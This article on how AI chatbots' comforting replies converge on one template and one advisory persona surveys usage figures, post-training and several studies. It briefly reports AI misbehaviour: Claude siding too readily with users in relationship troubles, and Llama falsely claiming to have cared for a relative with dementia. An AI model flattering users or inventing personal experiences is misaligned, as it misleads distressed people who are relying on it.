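# Homogenization of supportive language when many people seek comfort from the same AI models

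## How many people seek comfort from AI, and what would it mean for the replies to be the same?

Homogenization of supportive language means that the comforting replies people in distress receive become less varied. Researchers began to measure it closely in 2025 and 2026, when many people were already taking their troubles to a few AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Here, a seeker is a person who describes a trouble, and a supporter is the human or machine that replies. Seekers used to turn to many different supporters, each with their own habits, but now a single model replies to millions of them.

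According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an AI system almost always responds to a painful story with some mixture of acknowledgment, reassurance, reflection and support. Suppose three people write to a chatbot for comfort. A woman who feels guilty because she has just moved her father into a care home reads that she is carrying a lot of guilt, that her guilt makes sense, and that she might plan regular visits and talk to someone she trusts. A student who has failed the same exam twice reads that two failures must be exhausting, that anyone would feel discouraged, and that he might ask his tutor for feedback and go easy on himself. A man whose oldest friend has stopped answering his messages reads that the silence must hurt, that his confusion is natural, and that he might send one short message and lean on other friends meanwhile.

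None of the three seekers would notice anything odd, because each sees only one reply and it fits their problem. The similarity appears when someone compares the replies, so its importance depends partly on how many people receive them.

### How many people, and how many conversations

Recent US surveys give figures that differ by about a factor of three. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults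 who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health.

Much of the gap comes from the surveys' different denominators. About 51% of US adults don't use chatbots, as The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's data, so Pew's 10% of adults is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. The questions also differ. Elon's category includes people who rehearse a romantic conversation with a chatbot or would be unhappy to lose access to it, and many of them might say no if asked whether they use it for emotional support.

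British figures vary in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that a third of adults had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly 10% of them weekly or more and 4% daily. The headline of eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) describes this as therapy, which is much narrower than what the institute asked about. In a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 31% of regular users said they used AI for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

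*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison across countries, surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. On average, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support, with about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands and 59% in the UK. The British figure is hard to reconcile with the other two. The British participants were younger, better educated and of higher self-reported social standing than those on the continent. All three traits were associated with heavier use, so the sample probably explains part of the difference.

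Young people report more use than older people. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), one in five American adults under 30 said they get emotional support from chatbots. The best evidence of growth comes from two similar surveys of young people, taken a year apart. RAND Corporation researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% the year before. They estimate that this is about 8.2 million people, according to The Washington Times (2026).

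It seems that between a fifth and a third of chatbot users in the US and Britain have sought comfort from one at some point, and that a much smaller group does so every week.

Companies' own records look quite different because they count messages or conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorted a sample of consumer messages by topic and found that just 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which draws on the same research, reports a larger category, "expressing", at 11% of use, but it includes play and exploration. In 2025, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million randomly selected Claude conversations as affective, meaning that people came for emotional support, advice or companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat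 Logs* (2026) cites this figure alongside the survey results.

Anthropic's newer *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a higher share. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of those, or 6%, asked what the person should do in their own life. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because guidance includes questions such as "Should I take the job?" that need not involve distress, and because filtering for unique users stops heavy users, whose conversations may be mostly about code, from dominating the sample.

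The figures of a fifth of users and 2% of messages can both be right because people use chatbots for many things and seek comfort only occasionally. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in whole chat histories. In spring 2026, 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada donated 187,093 conversations and filled in a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. An AI classifier, whose labels the researchers had not validated, marked 6,639 conversations as being about mental health, which is 3.5% of the total and an average of nearly nine per person. The average share was 3.1% for people below the questionnaire's threshold for moderate symptoms and 5.7% for those at or above it. People at or above the threshold also did more of their chatting between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

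Heavy emotional use is also uneven across users. In 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that a small group of ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues in conversations.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even a small share of its users is a large number of people. If one in ten sought comfort from it in a given year, that would be over 100 million people, though nobody has measured the worldwide figure. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes OpenAI's estimate that over a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a week. That was about one user in 800, since the service had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

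Both kinds of count probably miss some conversations that involve emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this support often arises by accident, when someone who came for help with a task drifts into talking about how they feel. A classifier that labels each conversation by its main topic may label this one as help with an essay or a spreadsheet, and the person may not remember it as seeking support.

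Amat-Lefort and colleagues also found that 79.7% of the people who had used AI for emotional support used ChatGPT, so most of them encounter any patterns its replies share.

### How a text predictor becomes a comforter

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. The first produces a base model, trained on a vast collection of books, websites and forum posts to predict text a word or piece of a word at a time. A base model has no settled role as a helper. Given the sentence "I moved my father into a care home today and I feel awful," it might continue with more of the writer's diary, a forum reply from a stranger who did the same thing last year, a tasteless joke, or an advertisement for the care home.

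The later stages, together known as post-training, give it one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example replies, so it learns to answer the daughter instead of continuing her diary. In preference tuning, the model typically writes two or more replies to the same message, raters pick the one they like best, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict what raters would choose and use its predictions instead. Reinforcement learning is a broader method in which the model produces an answer, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a model of raters, an automatic test, or a grader that applies written principles.

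Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 it found Claude too ready to take the user's side in relationship troubles. It described the patterns of pressure that had led to this, built artificial scenarios from them, and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The next models agreed too readily about half as often in relationship conversations, though Anthropic cannot tell how much of that came from the new training data. The same document and the same kind of grader therefore helped shape the model's replies to everyone who writes to it about a partner.

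In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, explains the quality of AI comfort by comparing it to the guesses of a crowd at a livestock fair in 1906. Individual guesses at an animal's weight were poor, but their average was very close. He argues that a model trained on millions of human consolations similarly produces a synthesis that smooths out their extremes. This explains well why the replies are good, but less completely why they are alike. A base model can reproduce the whole range of human replies, including clumsy and eccentric ones, and much of the narrowing seems to come with post-training.

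### Where the sameness can lie

"The replies are all the same" can refer to four different sets of replies. They may come from one conversation, if the daughter writes back five times and every answer begins by restating what she has just written. They may be one model's replies to different users, as with the three seekers above. They may come from several models, if the student sends his message to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and cannot tell the answers apart. Or they may come from people, if the student's friends have read so many chatbot replies that they begin to console him the same way, without using a chatbot themselves.

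The remedies differ accordingly. Someone who tires of one model's manner can open another app, but this helps only if the other model behaves differently. Personalisation, where a model adapts to what it knows about the individual, might reduce the sameness of one model's replies to different users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships over five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a questionnaire-based profile for others, and no information about the rest. How close participants felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on tailoring. Tailored replies can also remain much alike. A model that remembers the daughter's brother can bring him into its advice and still open with the same restatement and reassurance.

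That last example depends on the level at which two texts are alike. They may share words, sentence patterns such as "It makes sense that you feel…", tactics, or the substance of their advice. A tactic is what a phrase does for the seeker: validating a feeling, paraphrasing the story, advising, asking a question, or disclosing a similar experience. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, outside emotional support, that found models repeating themselves in vocabulary, in syntax and in the way a whole text unfolds.

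A set of texts can vary at one of these levels and be the same at another. For example, "You are carrying a lot of guilt, and any loving daughter would" and "Failing twice knocks the confidence out of most students" share almost no words, yet both paraphrase a trouble and then present the feeling as normal. Two replies to the man with the silent friend, on the other hand, could match word for word until the last line, where one tells him to write again and the other tells him to let it rest. Their wording and tactics would be nearly identical, but their advice would be opposite. A study that counted shared words would rate the first pair as varied and the second as uniform, even though the difference in the second pair matters more to someone deciding what to do about a friend.

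AI replies can be as varied as human ones when examined individually, but more alike when compared with each other. In a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues of models that have since been replaced, replies from GPT-4 Turbo contained 5.50 different tactics on average, and replies by human writers 5.49. Across replies, the model kept using the same few tactics, while people's choices varied more.

### Measuring it

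Embedding similarity is a common measure of how alike two texts are. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the score measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is close to 1 for paraphrases of the same sentence and much lower for texts on unrelated subjects. Researchers can score millions of pairs because no one has to read them, and the score detects similarities that a count of shared words would miss.

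Its weakness is that it mostly measures a text's topic. The replies to the daughter and the student use the same tactics, but they would score as fairly different because one is about a care home and the other is about an exam. The two replies to the man would score as nearly identical despite giving opposite advice. Someone has to label the tactics in each reply to find out whether they are the same.

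Any such score also needs a baseline that shows how alike the texts would be anyway. Two replies to one message will resemble each other whoever writes them, since both have to mention the father and the care home. The usual baseline is human answers to the same message, and it can change the meaning of a result considerably. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that a single template, in which paraphrase and validation come first and advice or information follows, matched 88% to 92% of the replies from each of three models. It also matched 61% of the replies that people wrote, so a large part of the pattern is how people tend to comfort someone in writing. The models account for the difference between 61% and about 90%.

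The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. For that comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues used hired writers with a background in psychology, who disclosed something from their own lives in 17.2% of their replies. In a second comparison, they used well-rated Reddit comments, 68.2% of which included such a disclosure. A model that never discloses anything therefore differs somewhat from the hired writers but greatly from the Reddit commenters.

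Once researchers have sorted replies into kinds, they can measure variety with the effective number, which is the number of equally common kinds that would give the variety observed. It equals the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next item is. A simple count of kinds is misleading because it gives a kind that appears once in a thousand replies the same weight as one that appears in half of them. The effective number gives the rare kind less weight.

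If a supporter reassures in 90% of replies and challenges in 10%, the entropy is the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed, or −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325. The exponential of 0.325 is about 1.4, which is the effective number of approaches this supporter uses. An even split between the two would give exactly 2, and reassurance every time would give 1. With four approaches used 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, the effective number is about 2.6.

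The result depends on how narrow the categories of reply are. Splitting "challenges" into "challenges the facts" and "challenges the plan" raises the effective number even though no reply has changed. An effective number of 1.4 is therefore useful mainly in comparison with the figure for human supporters whose replies were sorted the same way.

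## Do comforting replies follow one template?

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that a single template fitted most of the comforting replies from each of the six models they tested. For their April 2026 paper, they gathered 4,555 comforting replies to Reddit posts, 3,265 from models and 1,290 from people. They divided each reply into phrases, labelled every phrase with its tactic, and looked at the order of the labels. The template fitted between 60% and 90% of each model's replies, compared with 40% of the replies in one group of people and 6% in another.

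### The ten tactics

Three raters started with a list of tactics drawn from the psychology of empathy and social support, revised it while reading replies sentence by sentence, and settled on ten. The examples in the table are invented responses to the student who has failed the same exam twice.

| Tactic | Letter in the template | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the trouble or the feeling | "So you've now failed it twice." |
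| Validation | V | Presents the feeling as normal or justified | "Anyone would be discouraged." |
| Emotional expression | X | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "Oh no, I'm so sorry." |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the seeker's strength or worth | "You've worked incredibly hard." |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers a different way to see the situation | "One exam won't decide your career." |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Go through the paper with your tutor." |
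| Information | I | States a fact or points to a resource | "Practice tests work better than rereading." |
| Questioning | none | Asks about the situation or the feeling | "Which part went wrong?" |
| Assistance | none | Offers the supporter's own help | "I can test you on Sunday." |
| Self-disclosure | none | Tells something from the supporter's life | "I failed my driving test four times." |

A single sentence often contains two tactics. For example, the raters gave "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" two labels because the opening words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing.

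This labelling takes judgement. On a trial set of 100 replies, the raters' agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less about sequences. On average, a sequence was about 10.6 tactics long, and turning one rater's sequence for a reply into another's took 3.7 changes. One rater then labelled the remaining replies alone.

The raters also dropped a few tactics that they saw too rarely to count, such as thanking the seeker for sharing, promising to pray for them, or calling them "honey". Human writers sometimes did these things, so the list probably makes people look more uniform than they are, but only slightly, since less than 3% of the text fell outside the ten tactics.

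### Who wrote the replies

The first study used 101 posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven hired freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. They were told to write as a close friend would, at any length. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts, for a total of 303 replies. The models were prompted to act as peer supporters and write an appropriate and empathic response of 100 to 150 words.

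The second study used 1,000 posts from seven Reddit communities and later versions of the same models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models produced 2,962 replies rather than 3,000 because a content filter stopped GPT-4o from answering 38 posts. The human reply to each post was the highest-voted comment of at least 100 words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the replies because there was far too much text to label by hand.

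In the first study, people and models favoured the same tactics, but the models used them in nearly every reply. The hired writers paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%. The models paraphrased in 97% to 100%, validated in 90% to 96% and gave advice in 89% to 99%. The models rarely used the tactics that people used less often. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 6% of its replies and never offered help of its own, while Qwen2.5 asked a question in about 1% and offered help in about 1%.

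None of the three models' replies disclosed a similar experience, compared with 17% of the hired writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments. Most of the commenters presumably responded because something in the post had happened to them too, whereas the hired writers had to answer whatever they received.

Gueorguieva and colleagues correlated how often each tactic appeared in different sets of replies, where 1 would mean an identical profile. The correlation between the two human groups was only 0.37. Between each model and its successor, it was 0.85 to 0.89, even though the posts and the labelling method had changed. The models' profile shifted in one respect. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave advice in only about 55% of their replies, far less often than their predecessors, but still paraphrased and validated nearly every time.

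### Reading the pattern

A profile of this kind leaves out order. To capture it, the researchers wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per tactic, and searched the strings with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to find patterns in text. The template opens like this:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

Each part describes one stretch of the reply.

- `^` marks the start, so the pattern has to fit from the very first tactic.
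- `X?` is an emotional expression or nothing, since the question mark means "once or not at all".
- `[PV]+` is a run of paraphrases and validations in any order. Square brackets mean "any of these", and the plus sign means "one or more".
- `[XE]?` allows a single emotional expression or word of praise, and again this may be missing.
- `[AIP]+` is a run of advice, information and further paraphrase.

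Here is an invented reply to the man whose oldest friend has gone silent: "I'm so sorry. Your oldest friend has stopped answering and you don't know why. Anyone would be hurt by that. You could send him one short message and leave it there. Long silences often come from trouble at home or at work. How long have you known each other?"

The first five sentences are coded X, P, V, A and I, and the sixth is a question. The apology matches `X?`, the next two sentences match `[PV]+`, and the advice and the fact about silences match `[AIP]+`. No sentence matches `[XE]?`, which is optional. The reply therefore fits the pattern, which covers five of its six tactics, or 83% of the reply, and leaves out only the closing question.

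A friend in the pub might instead say, "Mine did this to me for most of a year. Turned out he'd lost his job and couldn't face anyone. Just go round there." This reply begins with self-disclosure, which the template's opening doesn't allow.

The full template adds two more rounds, each with a run of validation, emotional expression, praise or reappraisal followed by another run of advice, information or paraphrase. A short reply also matches if an earlier part of the template covers all of it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found these extensions partly by reading the data and partly with a search program, which proposed additions that would fit many replies and cover much of each one.

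In one example, the template covers 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply apologises, restates the problem, calls the passion understandable and praises the person for recognising the danger. It then lists six strategies, from time limits to therapy, most with a sentence on why they help, and closes by telling the person they aren't alone.

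| Writer | Replies that match the opening | Replies that match the full template | Share of a matching reply that the full template covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Hired writers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62% | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |

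The researchers built the template from the replies in the upper half of the table, so it was bound to fit those well, and the lower half is the real test. Llama's figure barely changed, from 85% to 83%, but GPT's fell from 83% to 69% and Qwen's from 90% to 60%. It's hard to say why, because the models, the posts and the labeller all changed. Even so, the lowest model figure is ten times the figure for the Reddit commenters who answered the same posts.

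### How much does a match mean?

The template is looser than its name suggests. Because paraphrase belongs to both main runs, a reply can match the opening without offering any advice. For example, "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" matches it with just a validation followed by a paraphrase.

In the second study, 55% of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 20% contained information, so at most 75% contained either. Since 88% matched the opening, at least 13% of replies matched it without containing advice or information. The models' replies are most consistent in how they begin, by restating the trouble and saying the feeling is reasonable, and they vary more after that.

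Roughly, a reply fits the template if it opens with paraphrase or validation and then avoids questions, offers of help and personal stories, at least until the template is complete. The invented reply to the man with the silent friend matches the opening but fails the full template only because it ends with a question. A model that ended every short reply with "Would you like to talk about it?" would score as highly varied, although its users might find it as monotonous as one that followed the template.

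The same rule explains much of why only 6% of Reddit comments fit the template. Two thirds of the commenters told a story about themselves, and any story near the beginning rules out a match. The rule can't explain the whole result, because about 32% of the comments contained no self-disclosure, and even if every match came from that group, only a fifth of those comments would fit the template.

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared models with people, but not with replies whose tactics had been put in random order, so their match rates reflect both which tactics a reply uses and the order they come in. Shuffling the tactics in each reply and comparing the new match rate with the original would show how much depends on each.

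Length is unlikely to be the main reason the models followed the template more often than people did. Only the models had a word limit, which could have left them less room to digress, but GPT-4 Turbo mostly didn't keep to it. Its answer about the video game was about twice the permitted maximum, and its replies averaged 234 words, the same as the hired writers'. It still matched the full template twice as often as the writers did.

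The difference in instructions is a more serious concern. Some of the contrast may come from the prompt, because "Write as a close friend" encourages stories and offers of help more than "write an appropriate and empathic response" does.

The labels in the second study are also less reliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested Claude's labelling on the replies that humans had already labelled, and its average F1 score was 0.70. F1 combines how many instances a labeller finds with how often its labels are right, and a perfect score is 1. Claude did well on self-disclosure (0.83) and advice (0.84) but poorly on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45). The gap in personal stories is therefore more reliable than the exact match rates, which depend on every label in a sequence.

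Two further weaknesses probably make the human figures too high or too low without changing the conclusion. Some of the hired writers may have used AI, since the researchers discarded only the obvious cases. If so, the true rate for people is below 40%. The human figures also pool many writers, while each model's figure comes from that model alone, so the pooled figures would not show if a person followed their own template in every reply. Pooling is right for studying what happens when one model replaces many supporters, but for someone who always confides in the same friend, the fair comparison is with that friend, who may be quite predictable.

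Two replies that match the same template aren't interchangeable, because each paraphrases its own seeker's post. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the effect to a cliché, a cadence that a reader may notice only after several conversations.

### The same tactics, turn after turn

Most people who confide in a chatbot write back after its first reply. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used the same ten tactics to study these longer conversations. They measured tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn. Suppose a model validates, paraphrases and advises in one reply, then validates, advises and asks a question in the next. It has repeated two of its three earlier tactics, so the stickiness for that pair of turns is 0.67.

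The AI data came from 322 real emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 1,719 replies in total. The human data came from 50 conversations between people, with 315 replies. Stickiness was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for GPT-4, 0.50 for Llama 2 and 0.27 for the human supporters. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns and asked questions in 25% to 34%, while the human supporters asked questions in 42%.

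An embedding-based score of how similar consecutive replies were in meaning did not show the difference, at 0.87 for people and 0.86 for the models. A count of shared word pairs did show some repetition by the models.

Reply length seriously complicates the stickiness figures. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used two tactics per turn. Longer replies contain more tactics, and a supporter who uses more tactics per turn will repeat more of them by chance.

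Zhan and colleagues' results for two small newer models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, show how large this effect can be. These models wrote 70 to 75 words per turn, used about four and a half tactics, and had stickiness of 0.51 and 0.57. If all ten tactics were equally likely, a supporter who used two per turn would repeat any given one 20% of the time by chance, and one who used four and a half would do so about 45% of the time. By this rough calculation, people exceed chance by 7 percentage points and the two models by 6 and 10. Most of the gap between people and the models would then come from the models using more tactics in each reply.

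Length probably doesn't fully explain the repetition. Zhan and colleagues also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not used it. Whether the previous turn had used the tactic made little difference for people but a large difference for the 2023 models. And even if a model repeats tactics only because its replies are thorough, the seeker still gets validation, advice and information in every message. But the length calculation weakens the claim that models are twice as bad as people at changing their approach.

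The Qwen3 results help with two other objections. The main comparison uses models from 2023, and its human and AI conversations come from separate collections, where people may have brought different troubles. Qwen3 is newer, and it answered the same 50 seekers as the human supporters. Its stickiness was as high as that of the older models. The test was still artificial, because a person had written all the earlier replies in each conversation Qwen3 continued, so it couldn't use its own earlier replies to avoid repeating itself. Both Qwen3 versions are also far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots.

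People rated the AI after 69 of the conversations, and those whose conversations were stickier said they were less willing to use it again, with a correlation of −0.287 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhan and colleagues call this direct evidence that repetition has consequences, which seems too strong. They tested eight correlations, and only this one was statistically significant by the usual threshold. Its p-value of 0.017 would not pass a standard correction for eight tests. Causation could also run the other way, if a conversation that is going badly makes both sides repeat themselves. Still, the other three correlations with stickiness were also negative, at around −0.16 to −0.18, so the result is worth testing in a larger study.

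### Evidence from 55 communities

An earlier, larger study, *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and De Choudhury, 2025), reached a similar result with a different method. It used 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit and the 138,758 comments people had written in reply. The researchers gave each post to GPT-4 Turbo, with no word limit and no instruction to be empathic, and also to Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B as a check.

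The researchers measured variety by turning every reply into an embedding and calculating how far the replies in each set typically lay from that set's average. The distance was 0.13 for people's replies and 0.06 for GPT-4 Turbo's, or 57% less. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B were in between, at 0.09 and 0.08.

Longer replies also tend to lie closer to the average, because the method builds each reply's embedding by combining the embeddings of its words. If words were drawn at random, doubling the length would roughly halve the distance. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were about twice as long as the comments (160 words against 77), which alone could produce a gap of about the size that Saha and colleagues found. But Llama 3.1's replies averaged 471 words and still varied more than GPT-4 Turbo's, so something besides length must make GPT-4 Turbo's replies so alike. The 57% does not separate that from the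 effect of length.

The frequencies of particular kinds of word are easier to interpret because they are shares of each reply, so they don't automatically change with its length. GPT-4 Turbo used "I", "me" and "my" 70% less often than the commenters, and words about the past 62% less often. The other two models showed the same pattern. The commenters told stories about what had happened to them, while the models described the seeker's present situation.

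Saha and colleagues also closely read the replies to 50 of the posts. GPT-4 Turbo usually acknowledged the difficulty first and then listed suggestions, and the same few, such as seeing a therapist or joining a support group, recurred from post to post. Gueorguieva and colleagues later formalised much the same order, but here it appeared without their prompt. The commenters asked for details before they answered. When someone asked about a drug, the model listed benefits and side effects, while one commenter said it had done nothing for them and another said it had stopped their hot flushes. A seeker who reads both comments learns that people's experiences differ and has two specific cases to think about.

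Saha and colleagues state that all three models show very similar trends, but the models' automatic scores for formality, empathy and politeness differ widely. GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.79 to 0.87, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B get 0.03 or 0.04, and the human comments get about 0.7 on each. Scores so close to zero on three unrelated qualities probably come from a fault in the scoring. The figures for variety and word use don't have this problem.

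Not every comparison finds the models narrower. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared support for people who had suffered verbal harassment and found that the models' replies emphasized diverse and active ways of coping more than replies from human supporters, expert or not. The models could still be following a template. GPT-4 Turbo's answer about the video game offers six different strategies, more than most friends would think of, but if a model gives every seeker a list of six, its replies are repetitive even though each one contains varied advice. A person who needs ideas may still be better off with such a list.

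### Newer models and other instructions

All six models in the template study have since been replaced, and none had any instruction beyond the short prompt. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on a recent model. It had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts three times each, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then checked the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours.

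Three of these behaviours soothe the seeker by calming them down, validating their feelings or affirming their worth, and each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. Three reframe the situation by suggesting another interpretation, explaining why the reaction is normal or gently questioning a moral judgement, and each appeared in 68% to 85%. The remaining three take the seeker's side, for example by agreeing about who was to blame, and appeared in 19% to 40%. A typical reply from a 2026 model therefore soothes and reframes in several ways.

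The roles changed the proportions only modestly. Compared with no role, both made the replies more soothing, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The therapist role increased reframing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the friend role reduced it by 0.08. What the seeker wrote affected soothing more than either role did. Replies to people who were venting were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing than replies to people who wanted advice, so the model adjusts to the kind of help someone seems to want.

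These results make it likely that newer models still rely on a small set of behaviours, but they don't show whether the models still follow the template. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies, didn't record the order of behaviours, and had no human replies for comparison. If Reddit commenters also soothe in 85% of their replies, the figures don't distinguish models from people, though the template study's findings on commenters make that doubtful.

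Instructions can also restore personal stories to AI replies, with awkward results. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, to respond as peers to posts in two online communities for people who care for a relative with dementia. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies, compared with 1.7% of Llama's, 0.9% of MedGemma's and 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's. Words about the past were also two to three times as common in the human replies.

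The models handled their lack of personal experience in different ways. GPT-4o mini spoke for carers in general, with phrases such as "many caregivers share these feelings". MedGemma reflected the seeker's emotions back. Llama sometimes falsely claimed to have been in similar situations itself. A model has no parent with dementia, so it can share such an experience only by making it up. The complete absence of self-disclosure in the template study is therefore partly a sign of honesty, and no model could honestly match the 68% of Reddit commenters who disclosed their own experiences.

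The models' replies still lack practical knowledge that people gain from experience. Goel and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the human replies by the kind of story they told, and the most common kind, at 26%, was about dealing with doctors, care homes, insurers and lawyers. One carer who had moved their father into a specialist home had learned to ask about staffing, medication and how the home handles changes in behaviour. Another had turned off the stove to keep their mother safe, but she found a way round it. The models covered the same subjects by suggesting contacting a social worker or a financial adviser. The woman who feels guilty about her father's care home could get validation from a model or a person, but she would be more likely to get the list of questions from someone who had needed it.

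None of these studies tested memory, which many chatbots now have. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a model with memory might adapt its mix of tactics to what each user likes. Their match rates are for models with no memory of the user, and someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may get different replies.

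## Is the advice the same too, or only the wording?

Recent models use similar wording and also take much the same approach to the person seeking help, across a wide range of personal problems. People giving advice are more willing to disagree with that person, scold them or simply tell them what to do. It is less clear whether models also recommend the same actions, because few researchers have compared their recommendations.

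Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, provide the main evidence on how models approach advice. They gave 1,280 Reddit posts to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models of late 2025, and compared each answer with the top-rated comment on the same post. The posts came from 13 communities on subjects such as depression, debt, weight loss, legal trouble and infidelity. Readers in one community, "Am I the Asshole?", vote on who is at fault, and Kumar and colleagues split its posts by verdict, making 14 contexts in total. The models saw each post without the name of its community.

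### Five advisory personas

An advisory persona is the approach a single reply takes. An AI judge identifies it by reading the post and the reply, then giving the reply two scores.

The first score, hedonic impact, is −1 for a reply that is hard to hear, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a soothing one. The second, agency and reality orientation, runs from −2 to +2. A reply earns +1 if it connects its advice to the person's situation and choices, and +2 if it addresses their values, habits or responsibilities in a way they can act on. Purely practical help scores 0. Blind validation scores −1, as do orders without insight. A reply scores −2 if it distorts reality or makes the decision for the person, for instance by claiming certainty about people it knows nothing about.

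The two scores together determine the persona. The replies in the table are invented answers to the man whose oldest friend has stopped responding to his messages.

| Persona | First score | Second score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | Soothing or neutral | Above 0 | "That silence must hurt, and you know him well enough to judge whether he needs a message or some space." |
| Stoic | Hard to hear | Above 0 | "You haven't mentioned asking how he is, so look at your side of the friendship before you decide he's dropped you." |
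| Technician | Neutral | 0 | "Send one short message suggesting a day and a place, then wait two weeks." |
| Enabler | Soothing, or neutral | 0 or below if soothing, below 0 if neutral | "You've done nothing wrong, and he clearly never deserved you." |
| Doomer | Hard to hear | 0 or below | "He's finished with you, so stop embarrassing yourself." |

The names fit borderline cases less well. A calm answer about a pension counts as a Healer if it takes the person's circumstances into account, even if it doesn't soothe anyone. A gruff but sensible "Just block him" would probably count as a Doomer.

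### Nearly every model reply is a Healer

The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, classified 99.8% of GPT-5.1's replies as Healers, along with 95.5% of Claude's and 91.3% of Gemini's, but only 46.2% of the human replies. It classified the other human replies as Doomers (20.9%), Enablers (20.2%), Stoics (7.6%) and Technicians (5.1%). The effective number of personas, which can be at most 5, was 3.87 for people, 1.01 for GPT-5.1, 1.24 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse".

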